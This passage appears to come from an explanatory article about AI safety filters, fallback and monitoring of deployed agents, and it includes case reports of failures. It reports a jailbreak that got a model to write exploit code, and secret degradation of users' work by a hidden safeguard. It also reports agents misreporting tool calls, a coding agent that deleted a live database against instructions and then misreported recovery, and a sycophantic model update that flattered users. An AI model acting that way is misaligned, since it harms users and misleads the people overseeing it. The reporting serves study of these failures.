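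These reports show that the filters made obvious mistakes, but not how often, because people rarely post about messages that went through. A one-word greeting that was flagged may also have reached the filter with other material. On later models, Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

Anthropic had expected the complaints. A spokesperson quoted in Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) said it was necessary to be "overly conservative" in biology. The company argues that a precise filter would have taken weeks or months longer to build, and that a broad one let people in every other field use the model in the meantime.

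### What fallback changes for the user

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 with and without a fallback model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's filters blocked, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted those questions as failures. The filters must therefore have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions.

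The same change lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A filter can therefore interrupt chemists and biologists constantly and still have a low average rate of interruption.

Long tasks may suffer more from a switch. On Agents' Last Exam, a test for software agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over some of the work. Opus 4.8's own pass rate was 15.8%. The switched tasks may have been harder to begin with, so the gap is only a rough measure of the effect of switching. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* adds that some switches happened mid-task and that the software recorded them in a separate log entry. A developer who read only the responses could mistake Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's.

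According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a conversation that switches from one of the later models, Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. The filter may then act again, because the flagged message is still part of the conversation. A single false alarm can therefore affect many later answers. If the user turns off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation instead, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

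Companies that use the API get a refusal unless they set up fallback themselves. If the online shop had built its assistant on Fable 5 in June without fallback, and the chemistry classifier had flagged a customer's question about whether two cleaning products were safe to use together, neither model would have answered. For Opus 5, the API returns such a refusal with status code 200, the web's standard code for success, and gives the reason for stopping separately, so software that checks only for error codes would miss it.

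Anthropic's billing rules provide some evidence of its filters' accuracy. To disrupt coordinated attacks, the company charges for some requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development filters block before the model has written anything. Anthropic says it doesn't charge for such blocks in other categories because these three had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. The cyber filter must therefore have had a higher rate, but the company doesn't publish the rates.

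### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that detected work on building leading language models, such as their training infrastructure, and made Fable 5 less effective at that work without telling the user. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original description, which Anthropic has since replaced. The possible methods included changing the prompt, steering the model's internal states and adding small trained components. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

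Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, the company explained its secrecy by saying that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and raise very few false alarms.

Critics objected to the secrecy and to the restriction itself. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried to do the same. Behnam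 Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that the rules would hinder people developing AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research.

Secrecy also made errors harder to find. Users can report a mistake when they see a fallback notice, but may never suspect a filter if they just get a slightly worse answer. Outsiders would have struggled to check Anthropic's claim that there were very few false positives.

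Late on June 10, Anthropic apologized and announced that requests flagged by this safeguard would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It warned that the change would cause more false positives until it improved the classifiers, because a visible safeguard is easier to work around. In an update to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust. Willison wanted the company to drop this category of refusals. Mowshowitz considered the restriction legitimate but the secrecy a serious mistake.

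### What the trigger rates count

Press reports have given both 0.05% and "under 5%" as the rate at which Fable 5's filters act. The "under 5%" figure comes from Anthropic's launch post, which reports that more than 95% of sessions in early data had no fallback. The 0.05% figure does not appear in that post. Noqta, a technology website, gives it as the share of tasks affected by the restrictions on AI development. Anthropic estimated that share at 0.03%, so Noqta's figure is probably an error. Constitutional Classifiers++ had a flag rate of 0.05% on an older model, which may be the source of the confusion.

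| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | Fable 5 sessions with at least one fallback, for any reason |
| 0.03% | Traffic that Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect |
| 0.05% | The same restrictions, according to Noqta |
| 0.05% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic flagged by Constitutional Classifiers++ in shadow deployment |
| 0.01% and 0.49% | Harmless test prompts that Fable 5 refused, through the API and on Claude.ai |

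Converting a rate per session into a rate per request depends on session length. If every request had the same independent chance of a fallback, fallbacks in 5% of sessions would mean fallbacks in 0.26% of requests at 20 requests per session, or 0.05% at 100. Flags probably cluster in sessions about biology or security, which would make the rate per request higher than these estimates.

The last row of the table can also mislead. Anthropic's test prompts covered 16 areas of its usage policy, and the test ran with model switching active, so an answer from Opus 4.8 probably counted as an answer rather than a refusal. If so, a filter that diverted every question about protein could still have a refusal rate near zero.

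### Suspension and return

On June 12, three days after launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

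Anthropic argues this bypass was minor. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. This is a good reason to think the examples in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could have made the model do, and Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

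The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company doesn't report how many more. Because Anthropic trained the classifier specifically to stop this technique, the 99% figure doesn't apply to unreported techniques.

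If Anthropic's account of the bypass is right, the new classifier interrupted programmers more often and added little security. It may have mattered more for settling the dispute with the government. According to Anthropic, the government's testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

The dispute exposed a lack of agreement on how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure.

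### The August update to the biology filter

On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users should now see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork.

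Fable 5 still falls back to another model, now Opus 5, on questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic treats these topics as dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge has uses in both medicine and weapons. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter can't easily distinguish that kind of research from an attempt to make a poison. Anthropic acknowledges that the fallback makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

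The 85% reduction applies only to biology fallbacks. If 4% of sessions had a fallback before the update and half of those were about biology, the total would drop to 2.3%. Anthropic doesn't give the actual split.

The 85% cut also gives a rough idea of how broad the first filter was. If the new classifier misses no more dual-use requests than the old one, at most about 15% of the earlier biology fallbacks involved content that Anthropic still wants to divert. The share from people who meant harm was probably far smaller. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but it gives no miss rate, so some of the 85% could be dual-use requests that now get through.

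Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, again describes two versions of the model, a public one with extra safeguards and one with fewer. The filters on Anthropic's other models vary with capability. Opus 5 has biology safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8, while the more capable Opus 5.5 has classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

### Trusted access

Trusted-access programs relax the filters for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Vetting lowers *p* in the earlier formula. Suppose a question about a toxin has a 2% chance of being malicious when it comes from an unknown user. If vetting makes malicious users 100 times rarer, the chance falls to about 0.02% for a vetted user. With a threshold of 1%, the filter should divert the unknown user's question and let the vetted user's through.

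Anthropic runs several programs that loosen its filters for some users. Partners in Project Glasswing, who defend widely used software, get Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. The Cyber Verification Program loosens the cyber filters on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 for people with a legitimate defensive purpose, but does not yet include Opus 5.5. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organizations more permissive biology safeguards for internal research. Anthropic also considers "account trust signals" when it refines the filters on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so two people who send the same message may get different treatment.

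These programs help established laboratories and security companies most. A student or independent researcher may have no organization to vouch for them and would keep getting the weaker model. Vetting also can't stop an approved employee from misusing their access, or a thief from using a stolen account.

### What the logs leave out

Fallback counts, like other records of flags, leave out misses. The Amazon researchers found their bypass by looking for one, and Fable 5's fallback rate could have been the same if the bypass had not existed. A falling rate can mean that the filter wrongly flags fewer requests, that it misses more harmful ones, or that frustrated biologists have stopped asking.

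Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic, including that of business customers, for 30 days to look for missed attacks. The records let it search for new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and help it find false alarms. Anthropic promises not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looks at it.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the retention policy would have exposed its private questions. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns business customers that safety monitoring and possible government access to data are now closely related.

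Alarm counts from companies that sell monitoring software are even harder to interpret. Techzine reports that Codenotary's AgentMon monitors more than three million AI agent interactions a day and raises an alarm on about 7% of them, or 210,000. The alarms cover leaked passwords and suspected prompt injections, but also abnormal retries and excessive token use. The total could therefore include both an agent that repeats a failed search too many times and one that exposes medical records.

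Codenotary attributes most of the alarms to unsafe or unexpected behavior by AI systems during legitimate work, rather than to outside attacks. False alarms during legitimate work would produce the same pattern. The report doesn't indicate that anyone checked a sample of the alarms, so their precision is unknown. Codenotary also has a commercial interest in reporting a high number. The 7% can't be compared with Fable 5's 5%, because the 7% measures alarms per interaction and the 5% measures sessions in which the filter changed which model answered.

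Checking a small random sample of alarms would make the alarm count much more useful. If reviewers examined 400 alarms and found 40 real problems, the precision would be 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 13%. Estimating misses takes far more work. If reviewers examined 3,000 of the 2.79 million daily interactions that raised no alarm and found no problems, AgentMon could still be missing up to about 2,800 a day.

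## Why monitoring lags behind failures

When a web service crashes, it returns an error, and monitoring software can alert an engineer within seconds. But when a shop's assistant quotes an expired refund rule, it returns a normal reply, and the shop may learn of the mistake only when a customer complains. Its engineers then have to work out from recorded data what went wrong and how many other customers got the same answer.

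### What a trace contains

Engineers call each step in an agent's trace a span. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, standardizes how software records traces, so companies can change their analysis tools without rewriting code. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) presents the project as ready for widespread production use.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, which define the names and meanings of the recorded fields, are less mature. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. Their status there was "Development", and the repository had no official release as of August 21. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) found no public timetable for a stable version.

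Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to return a lamp she bought 20 days ago. The table shows an invented trace of the run, with span names based on OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| Span | Time | Recorded details | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent shop-assistant` (the whole run) | 4.1 s | Agent version 2.3, conversation ID | none |
| `chat` (the model requests a search) | 0.9 s | 640 tokens in, 25 out | none |
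| `retrieval` | 0.2 s | Data source: help pages | none |
| `chat` (the model requests a return) | 1.3 s | 1,450 tokens in, 40 out | none |
| `execute_tool open_return` | 0.3 s | Tool name | none |
| `chat` (the model writes its reply) | 1.2 s | 1,530 tokens in, 45 out | none |

The assistant found the old help page, opened a return and told the customer that she was within the 30-day limit, but the limit is now 14 days and she was past it. The error column is empty because every operation in this run finished normally, and the conventions require an error type only when an operation ends in an error. Their examples are technical, such as a timeout or the server code 500.

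The other fields don't reveal the mistake either. The token count and running time would have been about the same for a correct reply. The data source field identifies the collection the agent searched, but not the page it found or that page's version. Prompts, replies and system instructions are "opt-in", so the trace contains them only if the team turns them on, and OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to include personal data. With the default settings, an engineer could see that the assistant searched the help pages and opened a return, but not that it relied on a 30-day rule.

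OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, says engineers rarely need to read the data in the rows to debug a slow database query, but usually have to read the prompt and the reply to debug a bad answer from a language model. Version 1.38 of the conventions added an event for evaluation results, so a verdict such as "wrong refund period" now has a standard place in the trace, but somebody still has to reach that verdict.

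Adding traces to each new AI framework also takes substantial engineering time, and the code needs maintenance as the framework changes, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the result.

Changes to the conventions can also create gaps. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, but OpenTelemetry says existing recording software should keep using its current version of the conventions by default. A company with several frameworks could therefore collect both names, and an alert that filters on one would miss calls recorded under the other.

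### No correct answer to compare with

To count wrong refund answers, the shop needs to know the right answer to each live question, but customers' questions don't come with answers the way test sets do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 teams about this problem. It describes coding agents as a rare case where answers can be checked quickly and automatically, because a program either compiles and passes its tests or doesn't. Most of the other agents had no such check.

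A team can write its own test set, but two of the interviewed teams spent months collecting and labelling data for theirs. Another team sells voice agents and sets up different tools and local dialogue for each client, so no single test set would fit all its clients.

### Outcomes that arrive weeks later

Sometimes later events reveal the correct answer. One interviewed team, which builds an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment, learns of mistakes through consequences such as financial losses or delays in a patient's approval. In the shop's case, the error might come to light when the lamp reaches the warehouse and an employee notices that it was returned too late. By then the assistant could have been giving the same answer for weeks.

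Many people who get a bad answer from an assistant never complain, and may just stop using it. Damon Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, argues that monitoring tools record this only as an unexplained fall in usage and don't connect it to the quality scores on the same dashboard. He proposes detecting such failures from patterns of use, but has tested his method only on synthetic data.

### Reading only a sample

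People can review only a small share of a busy agent's work. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an agent that conducts job interviews for the recruiting company micro1. The agent held roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week, and reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in about five months. That is about 120 a week, or between one in 260 and one in 750 interviews.

Small samples find common problems quickly and rare ones slowly. Suppose a fault affects one interview in 1,000. The chance that a random batch of 300 recordings contains at least one example is

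1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 26%.

The company would need to score ten batches to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of the fault, which takes 20 weeks at one batch every two weeks. At 50,000 interviews a week, 1,000 candidates would have encountered the fault by then. Even then, a reviewer who sees one example may not recognize it as part of a pattern.

The review also takes time. micro1 scored a batch about every two weeks, and reviewers signed off on half the recordings in a batch about seven days or more after the interview. If a fault began the day after one batch, the company would have waited nearly two weeks for the next batch and another week for the scores.

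Many teams save storage by keeping only some traces. OpenTelemetry lists fields that can matter for this choice, such as the operation, the provider and the requested model, which should be set when each span starts. The model hasn't answered yet, so teams can't use these fields to select traces with wrong answers. A team that chooses after the run ends can keep every trace with an error or an unusual running time, but these criteria miss the lamp trace, which has neither.

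### Limits on reading conversations

Reviewers may not be allowed to read the conversations they need. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents with deployed agents said their agents retrieve confidential data. The teams interviewed protected privacy mainly through contracts that stop the model's provider from training on their users' data. These contracts don't determine which of the company's own employees may read a customer's messages or how long the company may keep them.

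Removing personal details reduces this risk but can make the records less useful. The shop could replace names and addresses with placeholders and still find the wrong refund period. If it also removed order numbers, the reviewer couldn't look up when the customer bought the lamp, and so couldn't tell whether the right answer was 30 days or 14.

### Unrecorded changes to the model or prompt

An agent can start failing even when its developers have changed nothing. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the requested model and the model that produced the response, so a trace can reveal a substitution if the provider reports it. But if the provider updates a model without renaming it, both fields stay the same. Even the provider name field can be wrong, because many services offer other companies' models through the same interface.

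Changes inside the company can be just as hard to see. If someone edits the shop's system prompt without raising the agent's version number, the default traces don't show the edit. A team that stores a fingerprint of the prompt (a short code computed from its text) with each run can at least tell when the prompt changed, without storing the prompt itself.

Model upgrades can also make an agent worse. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept older models running beside newer ones because an upgrade could break agents whose prompts and tests depended on how the old models behaved.

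The search step can change too. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) reports on a panel that named semantic and embedding drift among the causes of significant errors. For example, if the shop switches to a new embedding model but doesn't re-embed the pages already in its index, each search compares embeddings from two different models. The search still returns a page, but it may be the wrong one.

### Logs of intentions and records of effects

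An agent's own log records what it set out to do, which can differ from what happened. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports an early count by Sysdig, a security vendor, of about seven processes at the level of the kernel, the core of an operating system, for each action an agent logged. Sysdig argues that an agent can misreport a tool call but can't rewrite its interactions with the system.

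The argument is sound, but the seven-to-one ratio doesn't measure misreporting, because a single logged action, such as running software tests, can legitimately start dozens of processes. Sysdig also sells the product that records those processes.

The surrounding software writes the `execute_tool` span, so the span is more reliable than the model's own summary of what it did. However, it covers only the call and the immediate result. If the order system accepts the return request at noon and cancels it during nightly processing, the trace still shows a success. A kernel record wouldn't help, because the return exists only in the order system. To detect the cancellation, the shop would have to look up the order again the next day.

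### How teams evaluate deployed agents

Pan and colleagues collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025, in addition to their interviews. Their main analysis covers the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use. All the questions were optional, so the best-known results come from much smaller groups. The intervals in the table, calculated from the counts, show how much the percentages could vary by chance in a random sample of that size.

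| Result | Based on | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 74% use human evaluation | 31 survey responses | 57% to 86% |
| 75% have no formal benchmark | 20 interviews | 53% to 89% |
| 68% allow at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 60 survey responses | 56% to 79% |
| 66% accept responses that take minutes or longer | 53 survey responses | 53% to 77% |

The 74% figure shows that most teams use human evaluation. The paper's abstract says these teams depend primarily on it, but respondents could choose several methods, and 52% also chose LLM judges and 42% chose rule-based checks. The interviews are better evidence that people make the final decision. All the interviewed teams that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. Two of them had experts check answers with low confidence scores and a random sample of those with high scores. The random sample can reveal mistakes that the judge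 missed.

Teams without a formal benchmark compared versions on live users, collected feedback and monitored production data. These methods measure real use, but teams that rely on them find a fault only after users have encountered it.

If a person reviews an agent's work after at most ten steps, the agent can't continue for hours from a false assumption. But the reviewer still has to notice the mistake. An employee asked to approve the lamp return from the assistant's summary, "customer is within the 30-day limit", would probably have needed to know the new policy to object.

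Tolerance for slow responses leaves time for better checks. The gpt-5 conversation check mentioned at the start, which sometimes takes more than 12 seconds, is too slow for live chat but would add only about 4% to a task that takes five minutes. An agent with that much time could also generate several answers and compare them, or wait for a person. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background. The other five needed responses in real time, as the shop's chat does.

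Security got less attention than correctness. When respondents ranked five kinds of challenge, 38% put technical performance first, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. For security, the interviewed teams mostly relied on restricting what their agents could do. Some agents could only read data, some worked in isolated environments, and others had the same permissions as the user they served. These restrictions work even when monitoring misses an attack. Of the surveyed agents, 52% served a company's own employees, who are less likely than strangers to attack them. The restrictions may be harder to keep as agents take on more work.

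The sample limits how far these results apply. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through conferences, an online course and their own professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Companies also decided whether their staff could take part. The main results exclude agents that companies had withdrawn, though these might have had the worst monitoring. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are more than a year old, so the limit on steps may be higher now. Pan and colleagues recommend treating the results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed rates.

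Larger figures from vendors are harder to interpret. Sysdig's announcement cites a 2026 IBM survey in which 77% of organizations said AI adoption was outpacing their ability to govern it. The announcement gives no sample size and doesn't describe the respondents, and the survey question asks for an opinion. ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software, tracked more than 120,000 workers each quarter. Young reports that 82% of those who used AI continued from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% came to use it consistently in their work. A dashboard of active users would count both groups as successes.

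### Five months of scores for one agent

Zhang and Esposito's working paper shows how a change in the people who score an agent can hide a change in the agent. From March to August 2026, three reviewers watched 2,611 interview recordings in 14 batches and scored them using a checklist of nine areas, including interruptions, delays, frozen video and conversation structure. The index is the average of the nine scores, and the paper reports changes in it in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the index varies between interviews.

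The average score of the batch from date *t* is

*ȳ*ₜ = *θ*ₜ + Σᵣ *s*ᵣₜ*γ*ᵣ + noise,

where *θ*ₜ is how well the agent worked, *s*ᵣₜ is the share of the batch that reviewer *r* scored, and *γ*ᵣ is how far that reviewer's scores lie above or below those of a reference reviewer. If the shares change, the average changes even when the agent doesn't.

Reviewer A scored every batch, alone until May 21. Reviewer B then joined, and scored recordings from the same batches 0.79 SD lower than she did. In the batch of August 10 he scored 112 of 260 recordings, or 43%, which lowered the average by

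0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 SD.

Between May 9 and August 10, the agent's adjusted score rose by 0.48 SD, but its raw average rose by only 0.13 SD. Over the whole period, the adjusted scores improved by 0.53 SD in total, or 0.102 SD a month, while the raw scores had practically no trend (0.002 SD a month). A manager who looked only at the raw averages would have concluded that five months of engineering had made no difference.

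Batch date explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. The two main reviewers nearly agreed on whether the video froze, but differed by 1.40 SD on delays, where they had to decide how long a pause was too long. Reviewer B was stricter on some measures but flagged fewer critical failures, such as a lost session or badly mismatched sound and video.

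The adjustment assumes that each reviewer's standards stayed the same. The gap between the two reviewers varied from 0.53 to 0.90 SD, more than chance would explain, but it showed no trend. Reviewer A's scores, taken alone, also show an improvement of 0.124 SD a month. However, the data would look the same if both reviewers had gradually become more lenient.

Critical failures changed differently from the index. Their adjusted rate rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% around May 9, then fell to 2.5% by August 10. Some of these failures may have been faults in the recordings. Most involved sound and video that were out of sync, and the engineers found that when a candidate reconnected, a second recording could overwrite the first. The reviewers would then have marked the agent down for an interview that went well.

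### Movement between releases

micro1 released new versions of the agent on April 12, July 16 and July 29. The largest single jump in the index, 0.34 SD, came between the batches of May 21 and June 1, seven weeks after the most recent release, and nothing in the change log explains it. Zhang and Esposito suggest that someone changed a setting or a prompt stored outside the code repository, that the vendor updated the model without renaming it, or that different people were being interviewed. The April release may also have taken several weeks to show its full effect.

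The researchers couldn't rule out a change in the candidates, because the recordings included no information about the job or the person. Company-wide records show that software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and that fewer applicants came through referrals over the summer. An identifier linking each recording to a job would have let them compare interviews for similar roles.

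This jump was an improvement, but a decline of the same size could have gone equally unrecorded. Zhang and Esposito use the unexplained movement to estimate how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. If *P* is the variance (squared uncertainty) of the latest estimate and *q* is the variance that each further week adds, the uncertainty after *h* weeks is

√(*P* + *qh*).

The index moved by an estimated 0.086 SD in a typical week without a release, so *q* is 0.086², or 0.0074. The published forecasts imply a *P* of about 0.003. After five weeks without evaluation, the uncertainty is √(*P* + 5*q*) = √(0.003 + 0.037) = 0.20 SD. That is as large as the change around the April release, the biggest of the three, so a company could no longer tell whether a change of that size had happened.

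The five-week estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of one to 21 weeks, because 14 batches give little information about week-to-week movement. Most of the unexplained movement came in the single jump in late May, and the rest of the index is consistent with no movement. Based on this estimate, a quarterly review would probably be too infrequent for this agent, but another company would have to calculate its own figure.

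The checklist also missed a problem that a reviewer noticed. On a test channel where micro1 tried out changes before release, the reviewer's overall impression averaged 8.5 out of 10 in the four weeks before a decline and 3.9 during the worst weeks, while the index hardly moved. A form with only technical items would therefore have shown little sign of the decline.

Support tickets give some independent evidence that the released agent improved. From May to September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. The absolute number of interview tickets stayed flat while the number of interviews roughly doubled. The ticket records began on May 4, so they can't confirm the earlier rise in critical failures.

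Problems also weren't always fixed quickly once they were found. New scores arrived about every two weeks, but the released agent changed only three times in five months, and no entry in the change log cites a finding from the reviews. Zhang and Esposito therefore can't say whether the evaluation program caused the improvement. They also had no unevaluated part of the service for comparison.

### When a model does the scoring

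A new LLM judge can create the same illusion as a new reviewer. Zhang and Esposito recommend treating each version of a judge as a separate rater. In Valjakka and colleagues' test of factual correctness, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 15% of correct answers and Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 11%. If 95% of the shop's answers were correct and it switched from GPT-5.4 to Claude Opus 4.7 as its judge, false alarms would fall from about 14% of all answers to 10% at those rates. The dashboard would show an improvement although the assistant hadn't changed.

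A judge can also drift without a deliberate switch, since its provider may update it under the same name. The shop can detect this by having the judge rescore a fixed set of human-labeled answers every week. Because the answers don't change, any shift in the scores must come from the judge or its settings. The set should include recent kinds of questions, since the judge could get worse on new topics while its scores on old ones stay steady.

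When a team changes judges on purpose, both versions should score the same answers for a while, as reviewers A and B did. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater across all batches. They also advise reporting each area separately, because a single correction for strictness would have been wrong for most of the nine areas. Running both judges for a few weeks takes little effort and can prevent months of scores that can't be compared.

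### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Some companies will be legally required to keep logs. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify situations in which the system may present a risk and to monitor the system after it goes on sale. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organization using the system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection laws, provide otherwise.

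These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date covers uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products. An agent that evaluates job candidates in the EU would probably fall under the earlier date. The shop's refund assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

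Article 12 states the purposes of the logs but leaves most of their content open, and it doesn't generally require them to include the text of conversations. A company could therefore keep six months of traces like the one for the lamp, which record every step and show no error, and still be unable to find the customers who were given the wrong refund period.

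## Case reports of failures in deployment

Post-mortems and tribunal records show how long some companies took to find real failures. Seven cases from 2022 to 2026 have enough published dates to compare these detection times. Five involved products customers were using, and two involved agents OpenAI was testing internally.

### A wrong answer about bereavement fares

On November 11, 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement discounts. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The airline's policy page excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused.

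*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, records that the airline acknowledged its chatbot's error 89 days after the chat. Moffatt emailed a screenshot of the chat on February 5, 2023. Three days later, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The decision doesn't establish when the chatbot first gave this answer or how many other customers received it, so the fault may have been older.

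Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. (The tribunal's total for the two tickets is $10 less than the sum of their prices, so the award was probably $10 too low.)

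A groundedness check could probably have caught this error if it had received the policy page. The chatbot's reply linked to that page, which contradicted it, whereas in the lamp example the search found only an expired page. However, Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked. The chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the answer may have come from a script written by an employee. If so, proofreading the script would have been enough to catch the error, and the case is not evidence about language models.

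### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the code.

The safeguard in place was Lemkin's reported instruction to the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). Such an instruction makes a model less likely to act without approval, but if the model writes a command anyway, the instruction doesn't stop the surrounding software from running it.

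Lemkin found the loss himself and posted about it on July 18. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote "We saw Jason's post" in a reply that NDTV dates to July 20, so the company seems to have learned of the deletion from its customer.

The agent's reports were unreliable. It told Lemkin that rolling back the database wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying that it "panicked instead of thinking" and rating the severity of the damage at 95 out of 100. A model can produce such statements whether or not they describe what happened inside it, so they are poor evidence about the cause.

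A filter for harmful content would probably have passed the Replit agent's command to delete data from a live database, because deleting data is a normal part of software development. A permission check would only have had to detect that the command was destructive and that its target was the live database. In response, Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improving its rollback system and developing a planning-only mode for the agent.

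### An update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked a model update before release. The company ran standard test sets and safety tests, had experienced staff try the model, and ran an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. The test set results generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the update. Some staff felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers and launched the update. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy.

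The A/B test was unlikely to expose this fault. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also used these ratings as a measure of success. A model trained on the ratings will tend to score well on them, so the good result added little independent evidence.

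OpenAI recognized the problem by Sunday, April 27, three days after the rollout began. VentureBeat (2025) reports that many users had complained. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Despite this fast response, many people had probably already used the faulty version, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

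A guard model might have blocked the worst replies, such as those that supported a user's delusions. Most of the fault was harder to filter because praise for a business plan is acceptable in any single reply and is a problem only when nearly every plan receives it. A company could detect this pattern by sending the same hundred mediocre plans to the old and new versions of the model and counting how many each one praises.

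### Three infrastructure faults

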